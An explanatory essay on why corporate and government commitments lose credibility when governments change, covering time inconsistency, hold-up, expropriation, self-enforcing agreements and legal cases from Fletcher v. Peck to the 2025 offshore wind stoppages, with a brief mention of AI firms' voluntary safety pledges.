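# The credibility of corporate commitments across changes of government

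## Why does a change of government put a commitment in doubt?

Companies and governments make bargains that outlast the governments that sign them. A mining concession can run for thirty years and a power station for longer, while most elected governments face the voters every four or five. This makes it uncertain what will happen to a bargain when the officials who made it leave office, and how far anyone can rely on it beforehand. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have studied this problem for about half a century, mostly in relation to oil wells, copper mines, power plants and tax rates. It now also applies to the safety promises that AI developers have made to the White House.

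A commitment is a promise about future conduct, made so that someone else will act on it now. Its credibility is how likely an informed observer thinks the promisor is to keep it once doing so becomes costly. A successor government is one that takes office after a commitment is made and had no part in making it.

The credibility of a promise depends on how easily those in power can change it, as well as on its wording. The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast made this point in an article about seventeenth-century England, excerpted in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*. They argued that a rule the sovereign can easily revise affects an economy quite differently from the same rule when the sovereign cannot change it.

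An election weakens a promise in different ways depending on whether the government or a firm made it. A government may promise a firm something such as a permit, a tax rate or a price, and an election can replace the government that made the promise. Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000, which *The Political Economy of Commitment to Policies* (Delfgaauw and Swank, 2023) uses as an example, guaranteed investors an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years, or five full terms of the German parliament. A firm may promise a government something such as building a factory or testing a product for dangers before selling it. A change of government then leaves the firm in place, often with the same managers, but removes the government that wanted the promise.

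### Time inconsistency and turnover

A government can break a promise without acting in bad faith or changing its mind about what it wants. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that even a government that wants only what is best for its citizens, understands the economy, and never changes its aims will often want to abandon its own best plan when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

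"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose it is best for society that nobody builds houses there, and the government sincerely announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If houses go up anyway, protecting them becomes the better choice. Everyone can see this in advance, so nobody has reason to believe the announcement. People build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

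*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004), the background paper to their Nobel prize in economics, gives a tax example. A government must raise a large fixed sum from taxes on capital and wages, and people decide how much to save before the tax falls due. Before they save, the government wants a moderate tax on capital, because a heavy one discourages saving. Once they have saved, a tax can no longer reduce the amount, so the least harmful policy is to take all the income from capital before taxing wages. Savers foresee this and save nothing. The government then has to raise the whole sum from wages, which leaves everyone worse off than a moderate tax on capital that savers could have trusted.

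The algebra is short. Let S be the welfare of society, x₁ what people do early, x₂ what they do late, and π₂ the late policy. A government that picks π₂ only when the late date arrives chooses it so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the expected policy on people's early decisions. By the late date, x₁ is already fixed, so the government leaves the term out of its calculation. The two policies coincide only if the term is zero, which means that expectations did not influence early decisions or that those decisions did not affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness does not cause the difference. The late government takes full account of the future, but it has no reason to count an effect on decisions people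 have already made.

Turnover is a separate problem from time inconsistency, which even a government that never left office would face. A new government may want different things from its predecessor, and it did not make the promise, so a firm can have reason to worry about an election even when it trusts the sitting government completely.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a formula for inflation that can be used to separate the effects of time inconsistency and turnover. Unions and employers set wages in advance, which tempts the government to create surprise inflation because it temporarily lowers unemployment. Unions and employers learn to expect this, and inflation settles at α(1−k)u*/γ. Here u* is the normal rate of unemployment, k is the government's unemployment target as a fraction of that rate, α is the fall in unemployment from one point of surprise inflation, and γ is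 the weight the government puts on avoiding inflation. If u* is 5 percent, k is 0.8 and α is 1, a government with a γ of 1 gets inflation of 1 percent, and a successor that puts a quarter as much weight on avoiding inflation gets 4 percent. Unemployment is 5 percent under both because the inflation is expected. Time inconsistency therefore accounts for the first point of inflation, and turnover for the other three. If a binding rule had fixed inflation at zero beforehand, it would have stayed there whoever won the election.

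That last result is attractive to investors but a little alarming to voters, who hold elections partly to change policy. Delfgaauw and Swank model this tension. In their model, a politician promises a subsidy, citizens decide whether to invest, and the winner of a later election sets the actual subsidy. Departing from the promise carries a penalty that grows with the square of the gap, and the politician who makes the promise chooses how steep the penalty is. A steep penalty reassures investors, but it also stops the winner from responding to new circumstances. The model leaves out partisan politics, since the same median voter decides before and after the election. Even so, when only a minority of citizens has invested, the majority gains by cutting the subsidy, which makes the promise harder to believe. Holders of a concession or a permit are nearly always a small minority, and their position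 is worse still when the next government has different aims.

Glazer and Proost (2008), in *Signaling Commitment by Excessive Spending*, give two reasons why governments find it harder to commit than firms do. First, governments are harder to sue for breach of contract. Second, a firm's aims are fairly easy to guess, since it presumably wants profit, while an official's preferences may be obscure. Turnover makes those preferences harder to predict, because an investor has to estimate who will hold office as well as what that person will want.

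### Hold-up: a plant that costs 100

This kind of doubt does the most harm when someone has to spend money first. Once they have made an investment they cannot take back, the other side can demand better terms, which is called hold-up. The idea comes from the study of contracts between firms, but it fits governments well. Glazer and Proost mention investors in wind turbines, who may fear that after they have designed the turbines and bought the land, local opponents will press the government to cancel the subsidy and refuse the operating permit.

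Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a plant that will earn 30 a year, after running costs, for five years. The plant has no other use and no resale value. The current government promises not to take any of the income, and the firm believes it. But an election is due, and a new government may take half the income from year three onwards.

If the promise holds, the firm collects 150. If a new government takes half from the third year on, the firm collects 30 in each of the first two years and 15 in each of the last three, for a total of 105. If the probability of this is p, the firm expects to collect 150 − 45p. That is never less than 105, so a firm with no better use for its money would build even if it were certain that the government would take half in those last three years.

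Real firms do have something better to do with their money. If the firm could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, income that arrives in later years is worth less to it today, and the margin becomes thin:

| Return the firm could earn elsewhere | Income today if the promise holds | Income today if a new government takes half from year three | Firm declines to build if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
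| 0% | 150.0 | 105.0 | (always builds) |
| 5% | 129.9 | 92.8 | 81% |
| 10% | 113.7 | 82.9 | 45% |

A project that costs 100 and returns 30 a year for five years is worth 113.7 at a discount rate of 10 percent. If there is a probability p that a new government will take half the returns from year three, the expected value is 113.7 − 30.8p, and the firm will not invest once p passes about 45 percent. If the firm fears that the new government would take all the returns from year three, the threshold falls to about 22 percent.

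The probability p combines two guesses, the chance that the government changes and the chance that the new one breaks the promise. If the opposition has an even chance of winning the election, p is at most one half, even if it would certainly break the promise.

By the third year, the firm cannot recover the 100 it spent on the plant, and 15 a year is better than nothing, so it keeps running the plant after the new government takes its half. Taking half is tempting because the plant's output does not fall, at least for now. The harm comes earlier, to the sitting government. If p is 60 percent, the firm never builds, and that government loses a plant that it wanted and would have left alone. To get the plant, it would have to contribute roughly 5 of its own money at the start, just to make up for what its successor might do.

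Political risk can depress investment even if the feared regime has never appeared in the data. Glazer and Proost cite this result from an analysis by the economists Sumru Altug, Fanny Demers and Michel Demers of the risk that Quebec might leave Canada.

Governments can also lose out. Glazer and Proost point out that a city exposes itself to hold-up by a football team's owners if it finishes a stadium before opening talks with the team. A government takes the same risk when it gives a firm a tax break today in return for jobs promised later.

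### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, who coordinated Harvard's large research project on multinational companies, described how hold-up unfolds over the life of an investment. He called it the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. At first the company has the upper hand, because it can take its money to another country or because it knows how to extract a mineral that the host country cannot extract alone. The host therefore offers generous terms. Once the company has built, it cannot easily move its assets, which gives the host leverage. The longer the company stays, the less the host feels it is getting, particularly if the project is more profitable than expected and the profits visibly flow abroad. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) reports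 that Vernon summed up the host's attitude after entry as "What have you done for me lately?" Meanwhile local firms learn the trade, and the host needs the foreign company less. The host then raises its demands, which can range from higher taxes to outright seizure.

Even without an election, the government that signed a deal can tire of it. A change of government also brings in people who never thought the original terms were good and can say so without embarrassment.

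The classic case is Chilean copper, where the government of Salvador Allende nationalized the American-owned mines in 1971, within a year of taking office. According to research by the political scientist Theodore Moran, summarized by Eden and colleagues, one owner, Kennecott, had built alliances inside Chile and abroad and recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while another, Anaconda, had no allies in the country and got nothing.

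The pattern is less general than Vernon's phrase suggests. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He accepted the evidence that bargains obsolesce in mining and oil, but did not find the same built-in tendency in manufacturing. Eden and colleagues offer reasons: factories tend to be smaller and easier to move than mines, their know-how is harder to copy, and a company that keeps bringing new technology keeps the host dependent on it. In the Mexican car industry, the government's bargaining position was strongest when the foreign firms arrived, and weakened as they became established. The danger from a successor government is therefore greatest for a firm that has spent everything at the start, cannot leave, and has nothing further to offer.

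### Three ways a new government undoes a bargain

The plant example shows only one thing that can go wrong: the successor breaks the government's side of the bargain. This happened in Australia, where a Labor government introduced a price on carbon emissions in 2012. The opposition won the 2013 election and had abolished the price by 2014, so anyone who had invested in cleaner production lost the advantage it had given them. Oil companies in Venezuela and offshore wind developers in the United States have had similar experiences.

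A new government can also stop asking a firm to keep its side of a deal, without cancelling a permit or repealing a law. The firm made its promise because a particular government wanted it, and the new government does not check whether the firm is still keeping it. The voluntary safety pledges that AI companies made to President Biden's White House in 2023 faced this test when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In such a case the firm loses nothing and may well save money. The promise's intended beneficiaries are the ones who lose, and they were usually not involved when the firm made it.

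Finally, a new government can demand the opposite of what the firm promised. A 1965 American executive order required federal contractors to practise affirmative action, and many had to write plans for recruiting women and minorities. In January 2025 Trump revoked the order and directed agencies to make contractors certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. A contractor that had set recruitment goals to satisfy an earlier administration now had to ask its lawyers whether it could lose its contracts for keeping those goals.

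## Why would a government keep a promise it did not make?

A new government can abandon an inherited bargain, but it has a selfish reason to keep it if the bargain is self-enforcing. In a self-enforcing agreement, each side complies because it would lose more in future dealings by breaking the agreement than it would gain now. Such an agreement needs no judge, which is useful when one of the parties is a state.

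Suppose a government gains c in every period that it keeps its side of a deal with a firm, perhaps in taxes and jobs. It could instead break the deal, collect a one-time gain of g, and never do business with the firm again. Let d be the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one, so that with d at 0.9, a gain of 10 next period counts as 9 today. The future benefits of keeping the deal are then worth cd + cd² + cd³ and so on, which adds up to c·d/(1−d). The government keeps its promise if

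g ≤ c·d/(1−d).

With c at 10, g at 50 and d at 0.9, the future benefits of keeping the deal are worth 90 and breaking it brings in 50, so the government keeps it. The calculation doesn't depend on who signed the deal. A successor with the same c, g and d would also keep it, even if it had campaigned against it. But a successor that sees only half as much benefit in the deal, with c at 5, would break it, because the future benefits would be worth only 45.

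Elections also affect d. Suppose the government has a 0.6 probability of surviving each period and doesn't care what happens after it leaves office. A benefit next period is now worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, of the same benefit today. The value of future benefits falls from 90 to about 12, so the government breaks the promise and takes the 50. To keep the promise, it would need at least a 93 percent chance of surviving each period, which few elected governments have.

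*Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp, 2008) models a government that can seize everything a firm produces without legal penalty. A change of regime can suddenly make the government less patient, which sets off a seizure. Opp cites the political scientist Quan Li, who studied more than 500 expropriations between 1960 and 1979 and found more of them where governments changed often.

The figure of 12 depends heavily on the assumption that the government cares nothing about what happens after it leaves office. Politicians have parties, reputations and sometimes hopes of returning. If the government in the example values benefits that arrive after it leaves at about half of what they would be worth to it in office, the future is worth 50 again and it keeps the promise. This only works if it expects later governments to keep the deal too, because if it is sure the next one will break the deal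 regardless, caring about the future gives it no reason to keep the promise now.

### Parties that expect to lose and return

A political party usually outlives its leaders, so it may care about what happens after they leave. *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* (Alesina and Spear, 1987) examines whether a party can make a departing leader care about this too. In the model, each politician has a career of two periods, first as a vice-president and then, if the party wins, as a president who cannot run again. If the party does not intervene, the president follows her own favourite policy, whatever she promised in the campaign and however much she valued winning. Voters expect this and ignore the promise.

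In Alesina and Spear's model, the vice-president still has an election to fight, so she wants the president to stay closer to the middle. She offers a reward just large enough to compensate the president for doing so. When she becomes president, her own vice-president does the same for her. Alesina and Spear treat the reward as a simple transfer of well-being, but in practice it might be an ambassadorship or a loyal defence of the old leader's record. The arrangement lasts only as long as each vice-president believes that the next one will reward her in turn. Alesina and Spear compare this with paper money, which people accept because they expect others to accept it. If vice-presidents stop believing they will be rewarded, every president goes back to her favourite policy.

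Competition between two long-lived parties can also restrain both. Alesina had shown earlier that parties that compete repeatedly can settle on similar policies, because each knows the other will retaliate if it departs from them. *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-party System* applies this idea to the economic swings that follow changes of government, which such cooperation can reduce or remove.

Suppose policy lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with one party's ideal at 0 and the other's at 1. Each party loses 100 times the square of the distance between actual policy and its ideal. If each sets policy at its own ideal when in office, and each has an even chance of governing in any period, a party loses nothing when it governs and 100 when it does not, or 50 on average. If both hold policy at 0.5, each loses 25 every period. Restraint therefore adds 25 to the governing party's loss today and reduces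 its loss by an average of 25 in each later period. With a discount factor d of 0.6, those later reductions are worth 37.5 today, which is more than 25, so the party keeps policy at 0.5.

Suppose that whichever party governs has an 80 percent chance of staying in office each period. The governing party expects to spend less of the near future in opposition, so the savings fall to about 9 and it stops compromising. Turnover helps here because a party that loses office is still affected by what its rival does. It did harm in the earlier example because that government stopped caring once it lost office.

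Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2009), in *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy*, reach a similar conclusion in a much more general model. In it, the best outcomes are easier to sustain when power changes hands often, contrary to a common belief that a stable ruling group distorts the economy less. However, distortions do decline while one group stays in office for a long time.

Alternation in power gives a firm only limited protection because it favours policies that both parties can accept. It might preserve a moderate mining tax, but it gives a new government little reason to keep an unusually low one that its opponents set just before leaving office.

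A party's earlier strength can matter as well. Dixit, Grossman and Gul, in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, study two parties that divide a fixed amount in every period, with the party in power having the final say. No contract binds them, and they cooperate only because each expects the other to. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the governing party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last came to power. A firm therefore cannot judge the terms a party can get today from the latest election result alone.

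The evidence for convergence between parties is weaker than the theory. *Credibility and Policy Convergence* tests the theory on votes in the US House of Representatives from 1946 to 1994. Which party wins a very close race is largely a matter of luck, but the result changes each party's chances at the next election. If representatives were compromising because of those chances, their votes should shift when the chances do. The votes did not shift, which fits representatives following their own preferences better than it fits compromise. The study covers roll-call votes by individual legislators, not promises by governments to investors, but its result still makes it risky to count on alternation in power alone to sustain such promises.

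### Courts and divided powers

Even a government that wants to break a promise may need a second chamber, a coalition partner or a court to agree. The economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller examined this in a 1994 comparison of telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Telephone networks are an easy target for hold-up, because nearly every voter pays the bill and would welcome a price cut.

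Levy and Spiller argued that investors need rules that limit the regulator's discretion, some obstacle to changing those rules, and an institution able to enforce them. The right obstacle varies from country to country. A detailed statute offers good protection where several bodies must agree to amend it, but much less in Britain, where a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it likes. Britain therefore put important limits in companies' operating licences instead. Such a licence depends on courts that will uphold it against the government.

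More obstacles to government action do not always produce more restraint. *The dynamics of political compromise* shows that a constitutional supermajority requirement, meant to curb the party in power, can lead to less compromise. One explanation is that parties cooperate partly because they fear a breakdown in cooperation, and a rule that protects them when they are out of office reduces that fear.

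### People who come to depend on the policy

A policy can also create voters who will defend it. The Netherlands introduced a tax deduction for mortgage interest to encourage people to buy homes. The deduction badly distorted the housing market, and no treaty or contract guaranteed it to homeowners. But once most households owned homes, they had enough votes to protect it. Delfgaauw and Swank report that politicians considered it politically suicidal even to discuss cutting the deduction.

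In Delfgaauw and Swank's model, a subsidy can be credible without any formal commitment if at least half of citizens invest in expectation of it. When people expect the majority to protect the subsidy, the share who invest is 1/(1 + mθ), where m is the highest cost of investing that any citizen would face and θ measures how fast the subsidy's administrative cost grows. If m is 1 and θ is 0.5, two-thirds of citizens invest, and they will vote to keep the subsidy. If θ is 2 instead, only one-third would invest, so the majority would vote against the subsidy and people could no longer reasonably expect it to survive.

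Even in the favourable case, the subsidy can fail to win the majority it needs, because nobody invests if everyone expects that nobody else will. The same policy can therefore succeed in one country and fail in another with identical costs. Electric cars and rooftop solar panels can plausibly reach a majority of households. Delfgaauw and Swank doubt that windmills or hydrogen technology can, and copper mines certainly cannot.

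Firms need fewer votes to defend a policy, because they have money and employees. Glazer and Proost cite the economist Dani Rodrik's claim that a reform opening a country to trade will succeed if it makes firms that support it grow. They also cite work on the reverse, in which a shrinking industry loses the political support that kept its tariffs in place and then suddenly collapses. A new government that wants to end a policy can sometimes wait until the policy has too few supporters to protect it.

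Money already spent can have a similar effect. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and a new government thinks it is worth only 40. It would not start the bridge, but if its predecessor has already spent 70, it will finish the bridge for the remaining 30. Glazer and Proost use this reasoning to show how an official can make a project more likely to go ahead by committing funds early. Investors can also take the commitment as a sign of the official's confidence, since an official who doubted the project would be less willing to risk wasting the funds. Setting aside a petrol tax for a road can give this signal because the tax raises money even if the road is never built, whereas reserving the road's future tolls cannot, because without the road there are no tolls to lose.

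### Hostages

In medieval diplomacy, a king might hand over a relative to a rival as security for a treaty. The economist Oliver Williamson brought the idea into the study of contracts in a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*, using "hostage" to mean anything of value that a party loses if it breaks the deal. The best hostage is valuable to the party that gives it but of little use to the one holding it, who might otherwise be tempted to start a dispute as an excuse to keep it.

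A hostage is especially useful against a short-lived government because the penalty for breaking the promise does not depend on how long the government expects to last. The government with a 60 percent chance of survival stood to gain 50 by breaking its promise and to lose about 12 in future dealings. If it also lost 39 immediately, it would keep the promise. It makes no difference that a previous government put up the collateral. Opp gives the example of money in a Swiss bank account that passes to the firm if the government violates its property rights. He notes that enough collateral of this kind would remove the government's commitment problem, but it is difficult to persuade a government to put up the money.

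A firm can make seizure less attractive by keeping its know-how to itself. Suppose a mine pays the government 12 a period in taxes, and the state could make only 2 a period by running the mine itself. Cooperation is then worth 10 a period. With d at 0.9, future cooperation is worth 90, so the government forgoes a seizure worth 50. If the state's engineers later learn to make 8 a period, cooperation is worth 4 a period, future cooperation is worth only 36, and the government takes the mine.

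Opp finds that investment is possible only if the government is sufficiently worse than the firm at running the project. Up to a point, a government that gets better at running the project gains, because it can bargain for a larger share. Beyond that point, it is so tempted to seize the project that the firm has to invest less, and tax revenue falls. A government can therefore lose by becoming more competent, unless it becomes good enough to do without the firm.

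Opp gives the example of Bolivia, where Evo Morales won the presidency after announcing that he would expropriate the gas industry. According to Opp, Morales had to abandon the takeover in 2006 because the country lacked the expertise to run the industry. The companies' expertise helped them stay in the country, but it did not stop Bolivia from making them sign new contracts on worse terms that year.

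Venezuela is a harder case for the theory. Opp cites a study that put the efficiency gap between national and private oil companies as high as 50 percent, with Venezuela at the extreme. Yet Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, costing the company $4.5 billion. Opp's model allows for this, since a sufficiently impatient government will accept a badly run oilfield, but it means that a firm has to judge its host government's patience as well as its competence.

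Firms can strengthen their position by acting together. If several companies would all stop investing after the government seized one of them, the government would lose the benefits of every project at once. Opp thinks this threat is more believable when one conglomerate owns the businesses than when separate owners have to coordinate. He also explores payments to the government that rise over time, which give it a growing reason to stay in the deal. The reasoning is similar for investing in increasingly large stages.

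### The price of commitment

A government loses flexibility when it makes a commitment. An electricity price fixed for twenty years may turn out to be too high if the cost of solar panels collapses in year five, so governments may reasonably decline to commit even when they have the means.

Delfgaauw and Swank use their subsidy model to ask when governments will choose to commit. They compare a planner, who cares only about total welfare, with the median voter, whose preferences decide elections and who also cares whether she gains or loses money from the subsidy.

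The results depend on γ, the benefit the investment brings to society, and σ, the importance of staying flexible. The table gives the conditions for these results when σ and the highest cost of investing are both 1 and θ is 2.

| Social benefit of the investment, γ | Impartial planner | Median voter |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No commitment | No commitment |
| 1 to 1.41 | Partial commitment | No commitment, so nobody invests |
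| 1.41 to 1.5 | Partial commitment | Full commitment |
| Above 1.5 | Full commitment | Full commitment |

As the investment becomes more valuable, the planner moves gradually from flexibility to commitment, while the median voter switches directly from full flexibility to full commitment. Under partial commitment, she could still change the subsidy at a cost, and after the election she would be tempted enough to do so in her own favour. She can avoid that cost by choosing either full commitment or full flexibility.

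Delfgaauw and Swank see this pattern in energy policy, where some governments guarantee prices for two decades while others leave investors complaining about uncertainty. The economist Nicholas Stern has called for climate policy that is "predictably flexible", but Delfgaauw and Swank suspect that democracies may be unable to deliver it. They assume that a government can choose any degree of commitment and that later governments will respect the rules, so their conclusion applies most clearly where courts and contracts work well.

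Some critics object to commitment on democratic grounds. *Against Constitutional Excess* argues that the network of more than 3,330 bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors, has contributed to the decline of democratic constitutionalism. States turned to these treaties for stability and predictability, and in 1997 the World Bank encouraged such advance commitments as a cure for arbitrary government. The objection is especially strong when voters elect a government to change a policy and then learn that a treaty signed years earlier makes the change too expensive.

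The government that decides how much flexibility to give up may not be the one that later needs it. In *Thinking Ahead*, a study of investment treaties, Blake (2013) argues that international institutions make a government's promises more believable by making them more damaging to break, but also reduce its freedom to make policy, and that governments balance the two differently depending on how far ahead they look. A government that expects to be in office for a long time has a reason to want looser restrictions because it will have to live under them itself, while one that expects to lose the next election can benefit from the new investment now and leave the restrictions to its opponents.

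Delfgaauw and Swank note that adding electoral uncertainty to their model would give a government this further reason to commit. They think the extra commitment could help or harm society.

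## Can a government legally bind the next one?

A government that expects to lose an election may want to bind its successor. How far it can do so depends on the legal form of its promise. A minister's speech has no legal force, while a statute binds every official until the legislature changes it. Most of the promises that matter to firms, such as permits and contracts, fall between the two.

### From statement to treaty

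The table lists the main forms in the United States, roughly in order of how hard each one is to make.

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast | What undoing it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Whoever now speaks for the government | At once | Embarrassment, if that |
| Executive order | The president alone | The same day | Nothing in law |
| Permit | The agency that issued it, subject to review by a court | Days to stop work, months or years to cancel for good | Historically, little beyond legal fees |
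| Contract | The agency, by breaking it, or Congress, by changing the law | At once | Damages |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | Usually months or years | Votes, and whatever the other party wants in exchange |
| Treaty | In practice, the president alone | Often six months or a year after notice | The other country's promises and some of its trust |

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has legal force, but a new president can revoke it with a signature, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Regulations that agencies have issued under an order last longer, because to change one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that will survive in court.

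Statutes are harder to undo because repeal needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Budget bills are an exception, which is a risk for firms that rely on a tax break. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for wind and solar power that were meant to last into the 2030s. In July 2025 a new Congress cut them short in a budget bill that passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie.

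Two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the United States joins a treaty, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and others sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had needed the Senate's consent. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, and Trump took the country out of it in 2019 on six months' notice. Congress can make leaving harder by statute, and in 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

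*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), by the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, tests whether making a treaty is worth the trouble if one person can end it. It compares treaties with executive agreements, which presidents can conclude without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, usually because an ordinary act of Congress allows it. The data come from the State Department's published lists of agreements in force and cover roughly thirty years from the early 1980s.

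Many of those agreements were still running when the data stopped, so Nyarko could not average their lifetimes. Suppose the records end in 2012 and an agreement signed in 2005 is still in force. It may last another fifty years, so counting it as a seven-year agreement could greatly understate how long it will last. Nyarko instead used survival analysis, which doctors use to study how long patients live after treatment. It estimates the chance that an agreement will end in a given year if it has lasted until then, and it counts the 2005 agreement only as having lasted at least seven years.

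Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, but the Senate's vote may not be the reason. Presidents may reserve treaties for agreements they expect to last, and an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate supports probably has supporters in both parties. A foreign government can still learn something from the choice of a treaty, because a president who spends months winning over senators from the other party has shown that the agreement matters to him and has support beyond his own party.

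### Land, lotteries and savings banks

The Constitution gives stronger protection to some promises made to private parties. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres, most of what is now Alabama and Mississippi, for $500,000, or about 1.4 cents an acre. The buyers had bribed nearly every legislator who voted for the sale. Voters were furious, and in 1796 a new legislature cancelled the sale. By then much of the land had passed to other buyers, and one of them, Robert Fletcher, sued John Peck, the man who had sold him his share.

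In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not take back land that corrupt legislators had sold, even though voters had thrown them out over the sale. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that one legislature can repeal the general laws of an earlier one. But he held that the sale was a contract under which people had acquired rights, and that the Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts".

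*Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) limited a legislature's power to bind its successors. In 1867 Mississippi gave a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years in return for $5,000 upfront and annual payments. Soon afterwards the state adopted a new constitution that banned lotteries, and it prosecuted the company for continuing to run one. The company had paid for its charter, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. A state can therefore withdraw a lottery charter even after selling it.

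A state can sell land permanently, but it cannot sell an exemption from future gambling laws. Many of the promises that firms want most, such as a fixed safety standard or pollution limit, look more like that exemption than like a land sale.

The clause that protected Fletcher's title restrains only the states. The leading modern case on federal promises is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which grew out of the collapse of the savings and loan industry. In the 1980s hundreds of savings banks, known as thrifts, were failing, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to pay off all their customers. Regulators asked healthier firms to take over the failing ones and offered favorable accounting treatment in return.

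Suppose a failing thrift owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 80, and a buyer with capital of 5 takes it over. Under ordinary accounting, the merged firm owes 15 more than it owns. The regulators let buyers record the shortfall, here 20, as an asset called goodwill, count it towards required capital, and write it off over as long as 40 years. The merged firm would then still have capital of 5 on paper, and the government would avoid paying out 20. In 1989 Congress changed the rules so that goodwill soon stopped counting. Firms that had met the capital requirements no longer did, and regulators seized two of the three thrifts in the case.

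The government argued that it could not have promised to leave banking law alone, at least not without saying so in unmistakable terms. In his plurality opinion, Justice David Souter avoided this objection by distinguishing a promise not to change the law, which would stop a later Congress from governing, from a promise to pay if the law changes, which leaves Congress free to act and settles only who bears the cost. The thrifts claimed only that the government had agreed to bear the loss if Congress changed the capital rules. Three more justices reached the same result by different reasoning, and the thrifts won 7 to 2.

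This distinction allows an investor to hold a promise that a court can enforce without telling a legislature what laws to pass. Much of the law of investment contracts, including its compensation clauses and use of private arbitrators, rests on the same idea.

The remedy can be slow. Glendale Federal, the largest of the three thrifts, won $909 million at trial in 1999, lost that award on appeal, and received a new one of about $381 million in 2002, thirteen years after Congress changed the rules. A firm also has to show that it had a contract. The thrifts had documents setting out what the regulators had agreed to, but a company with only a speech, a press release or an ordinary licence will usually have much weaker evidence.

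### Britain: no fettering, and no binding Parliament

English courts have been less willing to hold ministers to their word. In 1918, when Britain was detaining neutral ships in its ports, the Swedish owners of the steamer Amphitrite asked for an assurance that she would be free to leave. British officials agreed, provided that at least 60 percent of her cargo was approved goods. The first voyage went as planned, but on the second the authorities refused to let her go. The owners had met the condition, and they sued for damages.

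The shipowners lost in *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v. The King* (1921). The judge held that a government cannot use a contract to limit its future freedom of action in matters that concern the welfare of the state, and that the owners had received only a statement of what the government intended to do. He accepted that an ordinary commercial contract does bind the government. Lawyers have since argued about which contracts qualify, because almost any large contract affects public welfare in some way. The owners had asked only for money, the remedy that later succeeded in *Winstar*.

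Parliament has more freedom still, because no British Parliament can bind a later one. In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army, and in 1964 the country's highest court ruled that the government owed the Burmah Oil Company compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retrospectively cancelled the right to compensation. A later Parliament could likewise cancel a British government's promise to pay a company if policy changes. In the United States, the Constitution's protection of property makes such a cancellation harder. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court ruled that insurance policies the government had sold to soldiers were contracts, and that Congress could not cancel them just to save money.

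### Offshore wind and the value of a permit

A developer may spend billions relying on a permit, as it would on a contract, but the agency has usually promised nothing in return. *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, describes the traditional rule that an agency may reconsider an earlier decision and does not need a better justification for the new decision than it had for the old one. The new decision only has to avoid being "arbitrary and capricious", the legal phrase for an action without adequate reasons.

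On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump withdrew the outer continental shelf from new wind leasing and ordered a review of existing leases. That spring his administration stopped work on Empire Wind, off New York, then lifted the order in May after negotiations. On 22 August it stopped work on Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was almost finished. The project had gone through environmental, defence and safety reviews under three presidents (Lanteri 2025, *Turbulent Times for the Wind Energy Industry*). A month later Judge Royce Lamberth blocked the order and called the government's explanations the "height of arbitrary and capricious" conduct.

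On 22 December the Interior Department cited national security and suspended work for 90 days at five projects totalling roughly 5.8 gigawatts, including Revolution Wind. The developers sued again, and from January 2026 federal judges let construction resume. The judge in the Revolution Wind case suspected that the security rationale "may have been pretextual", according to Breakthrough Journal's *Permitting Certainty Is a Bigger Problem Than Wind Farms*.

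The courts mostly sided with the developers, but a government can lose every case and still largely succeed in discouraging an industry. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast* (2026) notes that the injunctions came after weeks of idle construction and costly litigation, brought no compensation for the delay, and gave no protection against the next order. Even a short stoppage can be expensive, because wind farms depend on specialised ships that developers must book well in advance.

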